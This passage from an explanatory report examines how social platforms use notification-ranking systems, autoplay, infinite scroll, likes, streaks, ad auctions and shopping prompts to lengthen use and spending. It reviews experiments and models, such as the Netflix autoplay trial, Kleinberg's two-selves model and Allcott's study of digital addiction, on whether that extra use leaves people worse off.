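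Reversals are more likely when a company changes the quality or relevance of what people see, as it does when it filters notifications. But not every additional prompt eventually backfires. Pinterest tested a badge (the small mark on an app's icon that signals something new) for over a year. Daily active users rose by 7 percent at first, and the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent.

Workshop participants said that when a social platform changes its content ranking, only about half of the eventual effect on daily users appears within a month. If notifications work similarly, Twitter's experiment ended when about half of the effect had appeared.

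Facebook's test shows that a company can gain from sending fewer notifications if it waits long enough. The people in the test also benefited from being spared many irrelevant interruptions. The later rise in time spent is harder to interpret, because people may have come to trust the alerts and visited more willingly, or the remaining alerts may have been better at pulling them back. Either would increase time spent, whether or not people felt less stressed.

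Some people at Meta had proposed fewer notifications for a different reason. In June 2018, an internal presentation called "Facebook 'Addiction'" recommended sending fewer to curb problematic use, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, which is suing the company together with other states. The states also quote an email in which a vice president of analytics wrote that "we have abused the notifications channel as a company". Time spent had gone up by the end of the year-long test, a bad result for someone who wants to use Facebook less. If it had stayed down, a company that judged the filter by time spent would have had a reason to remove it, even if users preferred it.

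### Instagram's penalty for repetition

In September 2025 Meta described a newer system for Instagram that deals with a side effect of predicting engagement. Meta trains the models to raise click rates and time spent, and they tend to favour whatever a person clicked on before. Someone who often looks at one friend's stories may get notifications about little else, and Meta worries that people will find this "spammy" and turn notifications off.

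The new layer lowers the score of any alert that resembles a recent one. Meta gives the formula as:

final score = R × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

R is the score from the engagement models. Each p is 1 if the alert is too similar to a recent one in a certain respect, such as its author or the part of the app it leads to, and 0 otherwise. Each w, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an alert about a close friend's story scores 0.6, but Instagram has recently sent alerts about the same friend and about other stories. Penalties of 0.3 for repeating the author and 0.2 for repeating the format reduce the score to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. An alert about another friend's video, with a score of 0.4 and no penalties, now ranks first.

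Meta reports that the system significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the click rate, but again gives no figures. It plans to increase the penalties as a person receives more alerts in a short time, and later to use language models to reword alerts so that they sound less alike. The penalties change which alerts people get, but Meta still judges an alert's relevance by predicted engagement.

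### Systems that choose their own next move

LinkedIn fully deployed reinforcement learning for notifications in 2022. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward that added clicks and visits and subtracted a penalty for each notification. The software was trained on past records rather than by experimenting on live users, because a half-trained system might have flooded people with alerts.

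By 2025 LinkedIn had a replacement that was easier to train and adjust. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on sequences of past situations, actions and results. Engineers specify how good a result they want, such as one near the 70th percentile of recorded results, and the network picks the action that tended to go with such results. It can push an alert to the phone, show a badge on the app's icon or do nothing. In a one-week test, visits rose by 0.72 percent and notifications fell by 1.68 percent, with no clear change in the click rate.

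ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns the video app Douyin, previously used uplift estimates to plan each person's notifications before the day began, so the system could not react to what the person did that day. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that replaced it. Each time the new software runs, it decides whether to send something now and when to consider this person again. The next check might be in 20 minutes or in six hours. Some events, such as a live broadcast by someone the person follows, can also trigger it.

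In a 14-day test against the old system, the number of days on which people were active rose by 0.28 percent, and the number of people who revoked permission for notifications fell by 1.9 percent. The scheduling component cut the share of notifications that arrived within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36 percent. A better estimate of each notification's long-term value reduced the share of people who received more than 30 a day by 9 percent. The share who received none fell by 4 percent, and the share who received between 1 and 20 a day, a range that Zhang and colleagues call "moderate", grew.

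The system also learned to time alerts according to how much people used Douyin. If a heavy user had not opened the app that day, an alert became more likely as the hours passed, especially in the evening. For people who rarely used the app, an alert became less likely, because it was unlikely to bring them back by then. Ben may therefore not be the typical target. On a given evening, the person most worth alerting may be a heavy user who has stayed away all day, whether because of a long shift or a promise to take a break.

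The system Zhang and colleagues describe maximises the value of future activity minus λ (lambda) times the harm, where the harm is mainly people turning notifications off. ByteDance can change λ at any time without retraining the software, so it can choose how much annoyance to risk for each additional visit. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform, judges its new notification system by daily users, click rate and time in the app.

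Counting the people who turn notifications off gives a company a reason to limit how many it sends, but the count misses people who find them irritating and leave them on. As a result, people who tolerate more notifications will be sent more. The states suing Meta allege that it planned to use this difference in tolerance. They quote an internal strategy for "Teen Growth" that proposed taking advantage of teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications" to increase retention and engagement.

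## How do page design and shopping prompts add time and spending?

Once a notification has brought someone back to an app, the page layout affects how long they stay and whether they buy anything. Critics often compare features such as the endless feed to gambling machines. Experiments support some parts of that comparison better than others, partly because outside researchers can rarely change a single feature on a live social platform. One of the clearest single-feature tests took place on Netflix.

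### Autoplay

The last page of a newspaper and the closing credits of an episode give people a moment to decide whether to go on. Autoplay shortens that moment by starting the next video automatically, and infinite scroll removes it by loading more posts whenever someone nears the bottom of the page.

On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach. Autoplay is on by default, so the next episode starts after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. If autoplay is turned off, the viewer has to press the button to start it. Viewers can stop or continue with either setting.

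A small drop in the chance of stopping after each episode can add up over an evening. Suppose episodes last 40 minutes, and a viewer has a 40 percent chance of stopping after each one if they must press a button to play the next, but a 30 percent chance if it starts automatically. The average number of episodes watched is 1 divided by the chance of stopping, so autoplay raises it from 2.5 to 3.3 and lengthens the average session from 100 minutes to 133.

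*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured autoplay's effect on 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. The researchers randomly chose half to turn it off in their account settings, which disabled it on all their devices. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix, and the researchers compared viewing during the study with the previous six months.

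Without autoplay, sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter relative to the control group, a large effect, since the average session had been about 56 minutes. People also took 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions did not clearly change, so autoplay seems to prolong sessions rather than bring people back sooner.

People without autoplay also watched 21 fewer minutes a day relative to the control group. Both groups watched more than they had before the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The result for session length is easier to interpret because the control group's sessions stayed about the same.

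Netflix's records show what it played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and autoplay can keep a series running after someone falls asleep. Some of the time saved may therefore be time when nobody was watching.

Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on. One didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. About a third planned to keep it off, including someone who noticed they were on their third episode when they reached for the remote a third time.

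These results may not carry over to short videos, which give viewers a chance to stop every minute or so and often require a swipe to continue. On YouTube, the evidence covers how people feel, not how long they watch. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* and found that autoplay and recommendations mostly weakened users' sense of control, while search and playlists supported it.

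YouTube has also tried starting a video as soon as someone opens the app. Users reported that this happened even when they had switched autoplay off, according to Android Authority (2025). A Google spokesperson confirmed that it was an experiment to help people discover videos.

### Infinite scroll

A platform could isolate the effect of infinite scroll by giving randomly chosen users a feed that ends after 50 posts, with a button to load more. Outside researchers have instead mostly tested what happens when they interrupt people who are scrolling.

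Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, built a fictitious app with 30 posts and tested it on 30 students. Half could scroll freely. The others had to react to each post, or press "not interested", before seeing the next one. The students who had to react later recognised the posts much better, scoring 2.89 on a standard measure of memory, against 1.20 for the free scrollers. But they had spent 8.7 minutes on the posts instead of 3.3, so they may have remembered more because they looked for longer. Eight of the 15 students in this group found the design frustrating, and only three wanted more apps to use it. Both feeds ended after 30 posts, so the experiment couldn't show whether infinite scroll keeps people in an app.

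*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 84 people watched short videos that were periodically interrupted by a live view of their own face, a selfie, their name or a black screen. Cues that drew attention to the self helped people stop watching.

If interruptions help people stop, removing natural ones probably helps keep them scrolling. This is an inference, because suddenly seeing one's own face is much more jarring than reaching the bottom of a page.

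Staff at YouTube had similar worries. *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026), a selection of court exhibits by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, quotes an internal document on "prolonged unintentional use displacing valuable activities". According to the document, concerns were loudest about short videos, partly because of their "infinite feed experience". The quoted passage records concerns and reports no experiment, although the group's heading calls the infinite feed a "direct cause" of lost sleep among teenagers.

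### Likes as a reward

A like can reward the person who posted, and a visible like count can show others that the post is popular. Researchers have studied the reward most closely, using a theory psychologists developed for animals in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever brings food. The theory predicts that animals press faster when food comes at a higher average rate, because they would miss more food during each pause.

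Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, applied this idea to people choosing how long to wait between posts. Posting often takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. A simple formula for this trade-off is:

cost of waiting τ days = C/τ + R × τ

The best wait, in days, is τ = √(C/R), where C is the effort of posting and R is the average number of likes the person expects per day. If C is 40, the best wait falls from two days to one as R rises from 10 to 40. In the full model, people don't know R in advance and update their estimate after each post.

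Lindström and colleagues tested the model on more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. For about 70 percent of Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate did. When their estimated rate of likes was high rather than low, people posted again about 18 percent sooner, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 percent.

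Records like these cannot rule out other explanations. For example, someone on holiday may have better photos, which get more likes, and may post more often regardless of the likes. To test whether likes affect posting, Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes during a 25-minute online session. Each meme received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

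This is good evidence that likes can speed up posting. It doesn't show that the effect lasts for months or that likes make people scroll longer. Lindström and colleagues also write that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive.

Reward also explains only part of why people post. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models using data from 2,696 Twitter users. The best models fitted better than Lindström's and combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of the response. The most frequent posters relied more on habit, while younger people and women adjusted more to likes. If frequent posters act largely from habit, changing the number of likes they receive may do little to slow them down.

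### What happened when Instagram hid the count

In an internal project called Daisy, Meta tested hiding the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who had posted it. *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*, a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes the results using leaked company documents. On Instagram, revenue fell by 1.0 percent, give or take 0.9, and clicks on ads fell by 0.9 percent. Engagement also fell, both among teenagers and among users overall.

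The test hid like counts from other users, but people who posted could still see their own likes, so it kept the reward that Lindström and colleagues studied. One participant was pleased that nobody else would know when a post had flopped. Another said that a meme might be worth reading if it had a hundred thousand likes, but that they would otherwise scroll past it. Engagement may therefore have fallen partly because viewers could no longer quickly see what was popular.

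Teenagers in the test reported benefits for themselves and others, but Screenagers' *Social Media* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on an internal slide that read "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". Meta's researchers called the case for launching the feature a judgement call. In the end, Facebook (2021) announced that people could choose to hide the counts, which stay visible to anyone who never opens the setting.

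### Pull-to-refresh and the slot machine

People refresh many feeds by dragging the page down, then wait a moment and see either something new or nothing of interest. The gesture resembles pulling a slot machine's lever, and critics argue that it works the same way. Animals that get food at unpredictable intervals tend to keep pressing a lever long after the food has stopped, and gamblers may keep playing for a similar reason.

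*Infinite Scrolling, Finite Satisfaction* (2024) lists pull-to-refresh as one of five designs that exploit psychological weaknesses to increase the time people spend. This classification doesn't measure how much time the gesture adds.

The studies of likes don't test the comparison with gambling, because they examined the effect of the average reward rather than its unpredictability. In Lindström's experiment, the number of likes varied just as widely in both halves of the session. Researchers could test the comparison by giving one group anywhere from 0 to 19 likes per post and another a steady nine or ten. If the first group posted more, or kept posting longer after the likes stopped, unpredictability would be the likely cause.

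Feeds may also work differently from slot machines. A slot machine's maker sets the odds, but much of the uncertainty in a feed comes from what other people post. A ranked feed also shows the posts with the highest predicted scores first, so people who keep scrolling may find the posts less and less interesting and have a reason to stop.

### Streaks and defaults

A streak counter shows how many days in a row someone has done something. On Snapchat, for example, two friends keep a streak going by sending each other a picture or video every day. If they miss a day after 200 days, they lose the whole record, even though the message they skipped may be no more interesting than the one they sent on day two. People generally dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and here they may also feel they are letting down a friend.

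This mechanism is plausible, but heavy app use among people with long streaks is poor evidence for it, because close friends who talk every day will build a long streak even if they never look at the counter. A fair test would be to hide the counter from a random group and check whether they send fewer messages, and whether they miss the conversations or are relieved to drop them.

Defaults work because people tend to leave settings alone, whether because changing them takes effort, because they don't know the settings exist, or because they take the default for a recommendation. The Netflix experiment provides some evidence of this. Before it began, 62 percent of participants said they did not like episodes to play automatically, yet all of them had autoplay on. Netflix had put the switch in the account settings on its website, so participants couldn't change it from the television app,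 which most of them used.

After trying Netflix without autoplay, about a third of the group planned to leave it off, so the default had probably been keeping some of them on a setting they didn't prefer. But people can also keep a new setting out of inertia, and plans reported in a survey are weaker evidence than what people do months later. One participant said they wanted autoplay back because they liked "putting things back like they were".

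### How an ad wins its place

Advertisers compete for places in a feed through automatic auctions. If the platform simply chose the highest bidder, it would often show ads that nobody responded to. When advertisers pay for results, it can instead rank ads by the payment it expects:

expected payment = bid per purchase × P(purchase)

P(purchase) is the predicted chance that this person will buy after seeing the ad. Advertisers call the result they want, such as a purchase, a conversion. Some platforms also adjust the score for the quality of the ad. In this example, the numbers are invented:

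| | Running shoes | Phone case |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per purchase | $20 | $4 |
| Predicted chance of a purchase | 0.3% | 2% |
| Expected payment | $0.06 | $0.08 |

The phone case ad wins, although the case's maker bids only a fifth as much. If the person then watches several videos about marathon training, the predicted chance for the shoes might rise to 0.5 percent. That would raise the shoe ad's expected payment to $0.10, and it would win the next auction.

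Better predictions can therefore bring in more money from the same number of ads. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta's new ad recommendation model raised conversions by about 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*.

As with notifications, a high predicted chance of a purchase doesn't mean a high uplift. Someone who put the shoes in a basket yesterday may buy them today without seeing any ad.

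In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension. For some, the extension hid 82 percent of the ads, and their time on Facebook rose by only 6 percent. Facebook can therefore show people many ads without driving them away, at least in a web browser. For others, the extension replaced personally targeted ads with untargeted ones, and clicks on ads fell sharply. This drop shows that targeting works for advertisers, but not whether people were glad to find those products or bought things they could have done without.

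### A shop inside the feed

An ordinary ad sends people to another website, where they may have to create an account and enter their card details. An in-app shop such as TikTok Shop lets them buy the product in a video without leaving the app. Removing these steps is convenient for someone who wants the product, but it also gives them fewer chances to reconsider. The platform can also record the sale, which helps it predict what the person will buy next.

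In a live sale, a host demonstrates products while viewers comment and buy. Sellers can add a countdown to a price rise, which makes waiting seem costly. A notice that only three items remain suggests that the product is popular and will soon sell out. A coupon with an expiry date gives people something to lose if they don't use it. These prompts contain useful information if the deadline and stock figure are real, but they are dark patterns if those details are false.

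Customers spent an estimated $50.3 billion through TikTok Shop in the first half of 2026, 92 percent more than a year earlier, according to the research firm Momentum Works (倪, 2026, *TikTok Shop进入"专业者红利"时代 全链路操盘能力成核心门槛*). The United States accounted for $11.8 billion. Southeast Asia accounted for $34.7 billion, or about 70 percent (Wong, 2026, *TikTok Shop's $34.7bn Southeast Asia Sales Highlight Limits Of Payments Revenue*). These unaudited figures measure the value of goods sold, not TikTok's own income.

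Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok Shop drove more than $1B in early holiday sales* that American customers spent more than $1 billion in the TikTok app between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, over 85 percent more than the year before. More than 10 million customers bought something in that period, so the average customer spent around $100.

Short videos and the in-app store are driving most of TikTok Shop's growth, although live sales attract much of the attention, according to 김 (2026), in *틱톡숍 연매출 1000억달러 돌파 전망…성장 동력은 숏폼 동영상과 온라인 스토어*. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok UK publishes live shopping report*, reports a claim by TikTok's British arm that almost a third of live viewers have gone on to buy a displayed product in-store. People who choose to watch a sales broadcast are probably interested in shopping already, so this figure doesn't show how many purchases the broadcast caused.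 Growth in total sales doesn't show how much countdowns or coupons contribute either, because lower prices, more sellers and easier payment could all increase sales.

### Do purchase prompts work?

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American consumers an identity-theft protection plan to test how dark patterns affect purchases. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers charged no one and told participants the truth at the end.

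The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the page recommended accepting and made people go through extra screens to decline. The aggressive version added more screens and made people wait before they could move on. Slides by Strahilevitz (2022) give the results:

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
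| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

In the second column, people who left the experiment in frustration count as having declined, because they had not bought anything. Even on that stricter count, the mild version more than doubled acceptance and the aggressive one more than tripled it. Only the aggressive version provoked a backlash, so a company that wants to keep its customers might gain more from the mild one.

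In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested different kinds of dark pattern separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining were especially effective. Messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy. This is a reason to doubt that every countdown works, although a deadline may have more effect on a shopper who already wants a jacket than on the participants, who had not asked for the identity-theft protection they were offered.

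The experiments show that page design alone can greatly increase purchases, but the effect may be smaller or larger on social platforms. Participants saw an unfamiliar offer once, in a survey, whereas TikTok Shop's customers can compare products, read comments and learn which sellers to distrust. But those customers may also be buying from a host they like, and a platform can test its prompts on millions of people until it finds the ones that work.

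Sales figures also don't measure what buyers think afterwards. Suppose a shop shows a page to two random groups of 10,000 people each and adds a countdown for one group. Without the countdown, 400 people buy and 40 of them later regret it. With it, 460 people buy and 100 regret it. Sales are up by 15 percent, but each group has 360 buyers who don't regret their purchase. Refunds might reveal some of the difference, but many people won't bother to return something inexpensive, such as a $12 lamp.

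## Why can longer use leave a user worse off?

The countdown in that example raised sales only by adding purchases that people regretted. People can also regret extra time on an app, and a company that only wants happy users may still add such time by mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how this can happen. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

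### Two selves and one session

The model splits a user into two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person actually wants.

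Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the session continues regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

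A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self still wants more, and after each item there is a chance of 1 − q that it has had enough. If an event has the same chance of happening on every try, the average number of tries it takes is 1 divided by that chance, so rolling a six takes six rolls on average. The first phase therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

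In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but impulse can keep the session going. If the last item of the first phase did not appeal to the impulsive self, the user leaves at once and the second phase has no items. Otherwise another item follows, with the same chance p of leading to one more. The average number of items is 1/(1 − p) if we count the last item of the first phase, and p/(1 − p) if we don't. Each item in the second phase brings the reflective self nothing and leaves it worse off by W, so the phase is worth −pW/(1 − p) on average.

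Adding the two phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means how much better off a visit leaves the user's reflective self. If expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

### The same session length with opposite results

For example, a user might have W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, with a feed that never makes them keep scrolling on impulse, so p = 0. The average session is five items long and has a utility of 2.5. The company tests two changes. One makes the posts harder to stop scrolling through, and the other makes them interesting for longer.

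| Version of the feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3 |

In an A/B test, both changes lengthen sessions by 20 percent. A company that measures only session length cannot tell which one leaves the user better off and which one leaves the user worse off.

As the company raises p, sessions get longer. The user's utility reaches zero when p is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the average session is then 7.5 items. Above that value, the user quits altogether, so the sessions are longest at the setting where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

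People with better things to do quit at a lower p. With W = 1.2 instead of 1, the same user would quit when p reached about 0.56. Raising p can therefore reduce the number of visitors while lengthening the sessions of those who remain, and a company that tracks both has some warning. This is one argument for measuring retention as well as engagement, although retention would not reveal a fall in a session's utility from 2.5 to 0.1, because the user in the example comes back either way.

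### When engagement is a good guide

Not everything moreish is bad, because posts that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that an item's value also rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 now lengthens the session from five items to six and increases utility from 2.5 to 3.5. Past 0.5, sessions still get longer but utility falls, reaching zero at about 0.86. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until p reaches 0.5.

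Sessions can also be too long even when nothing appeals to impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need only one short video, but a series of ten would keep them watching longer. In the model, the series has a higher q and a lower v. With p = 0, raising q to 0.9 and lowering v to 1.2 doubles the original session to ten items and reduces its utility from 2.5 to 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's utility. They call such content salad, as opposed to chips.

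A company could look for signs of which kind of content it is serving. If many people leave when the feed suggests a break, impulse had probably been keeping them there, because a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Autoplay does the opposite by raising p. If a company turned it on and viewing of celebrity gossip rose much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip would probably be more moreish. The shorter sessions in the Netflix experiment fit this account, although many of the viewers wanted autoplay back.

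### What the model leaves out

The platform in the model is designed to maximise the user's utility, not profit. It goes wrong because it infers what people want from what they do, which is the assumption of revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider would have the same problem. Someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a person's feed using only records of past behaviour would end up favouring whatever produced more engagement.

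A real company also earns money from the ads it shows in the second phase of a session. Better information about users would correct an honest mistake, but it wouldn't remove that incentive.

The model also leaves out habit, so a long evening on the app has no effect on how strongly the app attracts the person the next day. It assumes that the reflective self knows how visits turn out on average and stays away once they are no longer worthwhile. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep visiting after that point.

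The most debatable assumption is that only the reflective self's preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might instead say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. One reason to favour the reflective self is that the impulsive self reacts to one item at a time and never compares the next video with an hour of sleep. But the reflective self can be wrong about what is enjoyable. An exhausted nurse may enjoy gossip videos after work that she would have called a waste of time when planning her week. Her plan may partly reflect what she thinks she ought to enjoy, but the model doesn't count the pleasure she gets from the videos.

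The argument can still hold if the pleasure of impulsive viewing has some value. In the version of the feed that is harder to stop, users watch an average of one extra item on impulse, giving up time worth 1. If the pleasure of that item were worth 0.4, they would still be worse off by 0.6, though this is a smaller loss than the model implies. Watching the item would be a good use of their time only if the pleasure were worth more than what they gave up. That comparison is difficult to make from outside, because people's reflective judgements can change with experience.

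One way to test whether people want to use an app less is to see whether they will limit their later use in advance. Someone who locks an app for the following evening is acting on that preference, which is stronger evidence than a complaint in a survey.

### An experiment on self-control and habit

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used such locks to estimate how much of people's use is unwanted. They define addiction as a self-control problem (people use more than they would have chosen in advance) combined with habit formation (use today increases the desire to use tomorrow).

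In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Without habit, it should have returned to normal when the payments stopped. Instead, the group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

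The researchers had announced the payments three weeks ahead, so someone who took full account of habit would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants correctly predicted that a period of lower use would have lasting effects, but their early reduction was only 12 percent of what the researchers' model would predict for people who planned ahead.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit they had reached. A person who always sticks to their plans would gain nothing from these limits. Although participants were not paid to use the feature, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent,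 over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

Earlier research on gym visits and similar commitments had raised an objection to such evidence, which is that people may accept a restriction to please the experimenter or because they misunderstand the offer. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, by which time a misunderstanding would have become obvious. Their estimates of self-control problems were even larger when based on how much people valued being paid to cut down. Participants who used the limits most also tended to report more signs of addiction in surveys.

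Allcott and colleagues calculate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is the estimate others quote most often, and it is larger than either the 16 percent or the 22 minutes. They reach it by adding habit to the effect of the limits. If a person overuses an app today, they want it more tomorrow and overuse it again, until their use settles at a higher level.

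The 48 minutes is therefore a model's estimate, whereas the experiment measured the 22 minutes directly. The reduction shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, though one might expect it to grow if habit amplifies the effect of limits as much as the model implies. Allcott and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to some loss of motivation. But they also assumed that limits remove self-control problems completely, and if limits remove only part of them, the true figure would be higher.

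### How much overuse, and for whom

Individuals differ widely from the 48-minute average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A platform would therefore misjudge many of its users if it treated every long session as a mistake.

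People can also overuse something and still benefit from it, as the user in the two-selves example does at p = 0.5. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. It compares this with estimates that a single large platform is worth between $50 billion and $300 billion a year to its American users.

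The participants in 2020 were volunteers with an average age of 34, and short videos have become much more popular since then. The experiment can't show what the figure would be for teenagers. The researchers guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and they expect that offering the feature without that guidance would have had a smaller effect. When they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

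The experiment can also help determine how strict a limit needs to be. Some participants could override a limit at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not override it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait might be enough, because the person would be choosing for a slightly later moment, when the pull is weaker. People can immediately override most limits built into phones. Allcott and colleagues are still working on the results.

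The brief also suggests distinguishing addictive features from simply engaging ones by what people would choose in advance. People would choose not to have an addictive feature, even though they use it in the moment, whereas an engaging feature makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both increase use, so a company would need to offer people the choice beforehand to find out which it had built.

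### Using a platform because everyone else does

Someone with perfect self-control can also spend time on a platform they would prefer did not exist. If all of a student's friends arrange their evenings on Instagram, the student would miss those evenings by leaving it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this happens among American college students in 2023.

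They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the app in three situations. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that anyone selected would receive it only if it was at least as high as the amount they had asked for. A student who overstated their price could therefore miss out on a payment they would have accepted.

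| Who leaves the app for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, after others at the university have been offered money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row shows what economists usually measure to find what a product is worth to its users, and by that measure TikTok looks valuable. The third row suggests that the average user would be better off if TikTok disappeared from campus.

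The two answers are consistent because a user who leaves alone also loses by being left out. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it. Leaving alone would make them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79, so they stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would prefer that nobody had it.

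The researchers asked similar questions about navigation apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or wanted everyone to spend less time on their phones. Students valued these apps even when the alternative was everyone losing them. The follow-up brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports why people kept using a platform they wished did not exist. The most common main motive was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok.

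### How firm is the evidence for a trap?

The result is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. On average, Instagram users would pay for a shutdown, but only 46 percent of them preferred one, compared with 60 percent of TikTok users. The order reversed when Bursztyn and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether users would rather live in a world without the platform. 57 percent of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33 percent of TikTok users. The answers don't have to match, because a four-week break on one campus differs from abolishing an app, but they leave the size of the trapped group uncertain, somewhere between a third and three-fifths of the users in the study.

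The shutdown never took place. The researchers had told students that it would go ahead if the study recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but it didn't reach that share anywhere. Instagram and navigation-app participants put the chance of success at about 45 percent on average, and those who thought success more likely were no less keen on a shutdown.

The students were also self-selected. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to deactivate their accounts. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, a smaller share than among those who agreed. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea.

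Such breaks may be hard to sustain. The middle row of the table shows that even after others had been asked to leave, the average TikTok user wanted to be paid $39 to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, those people have a reason to return as others leave.

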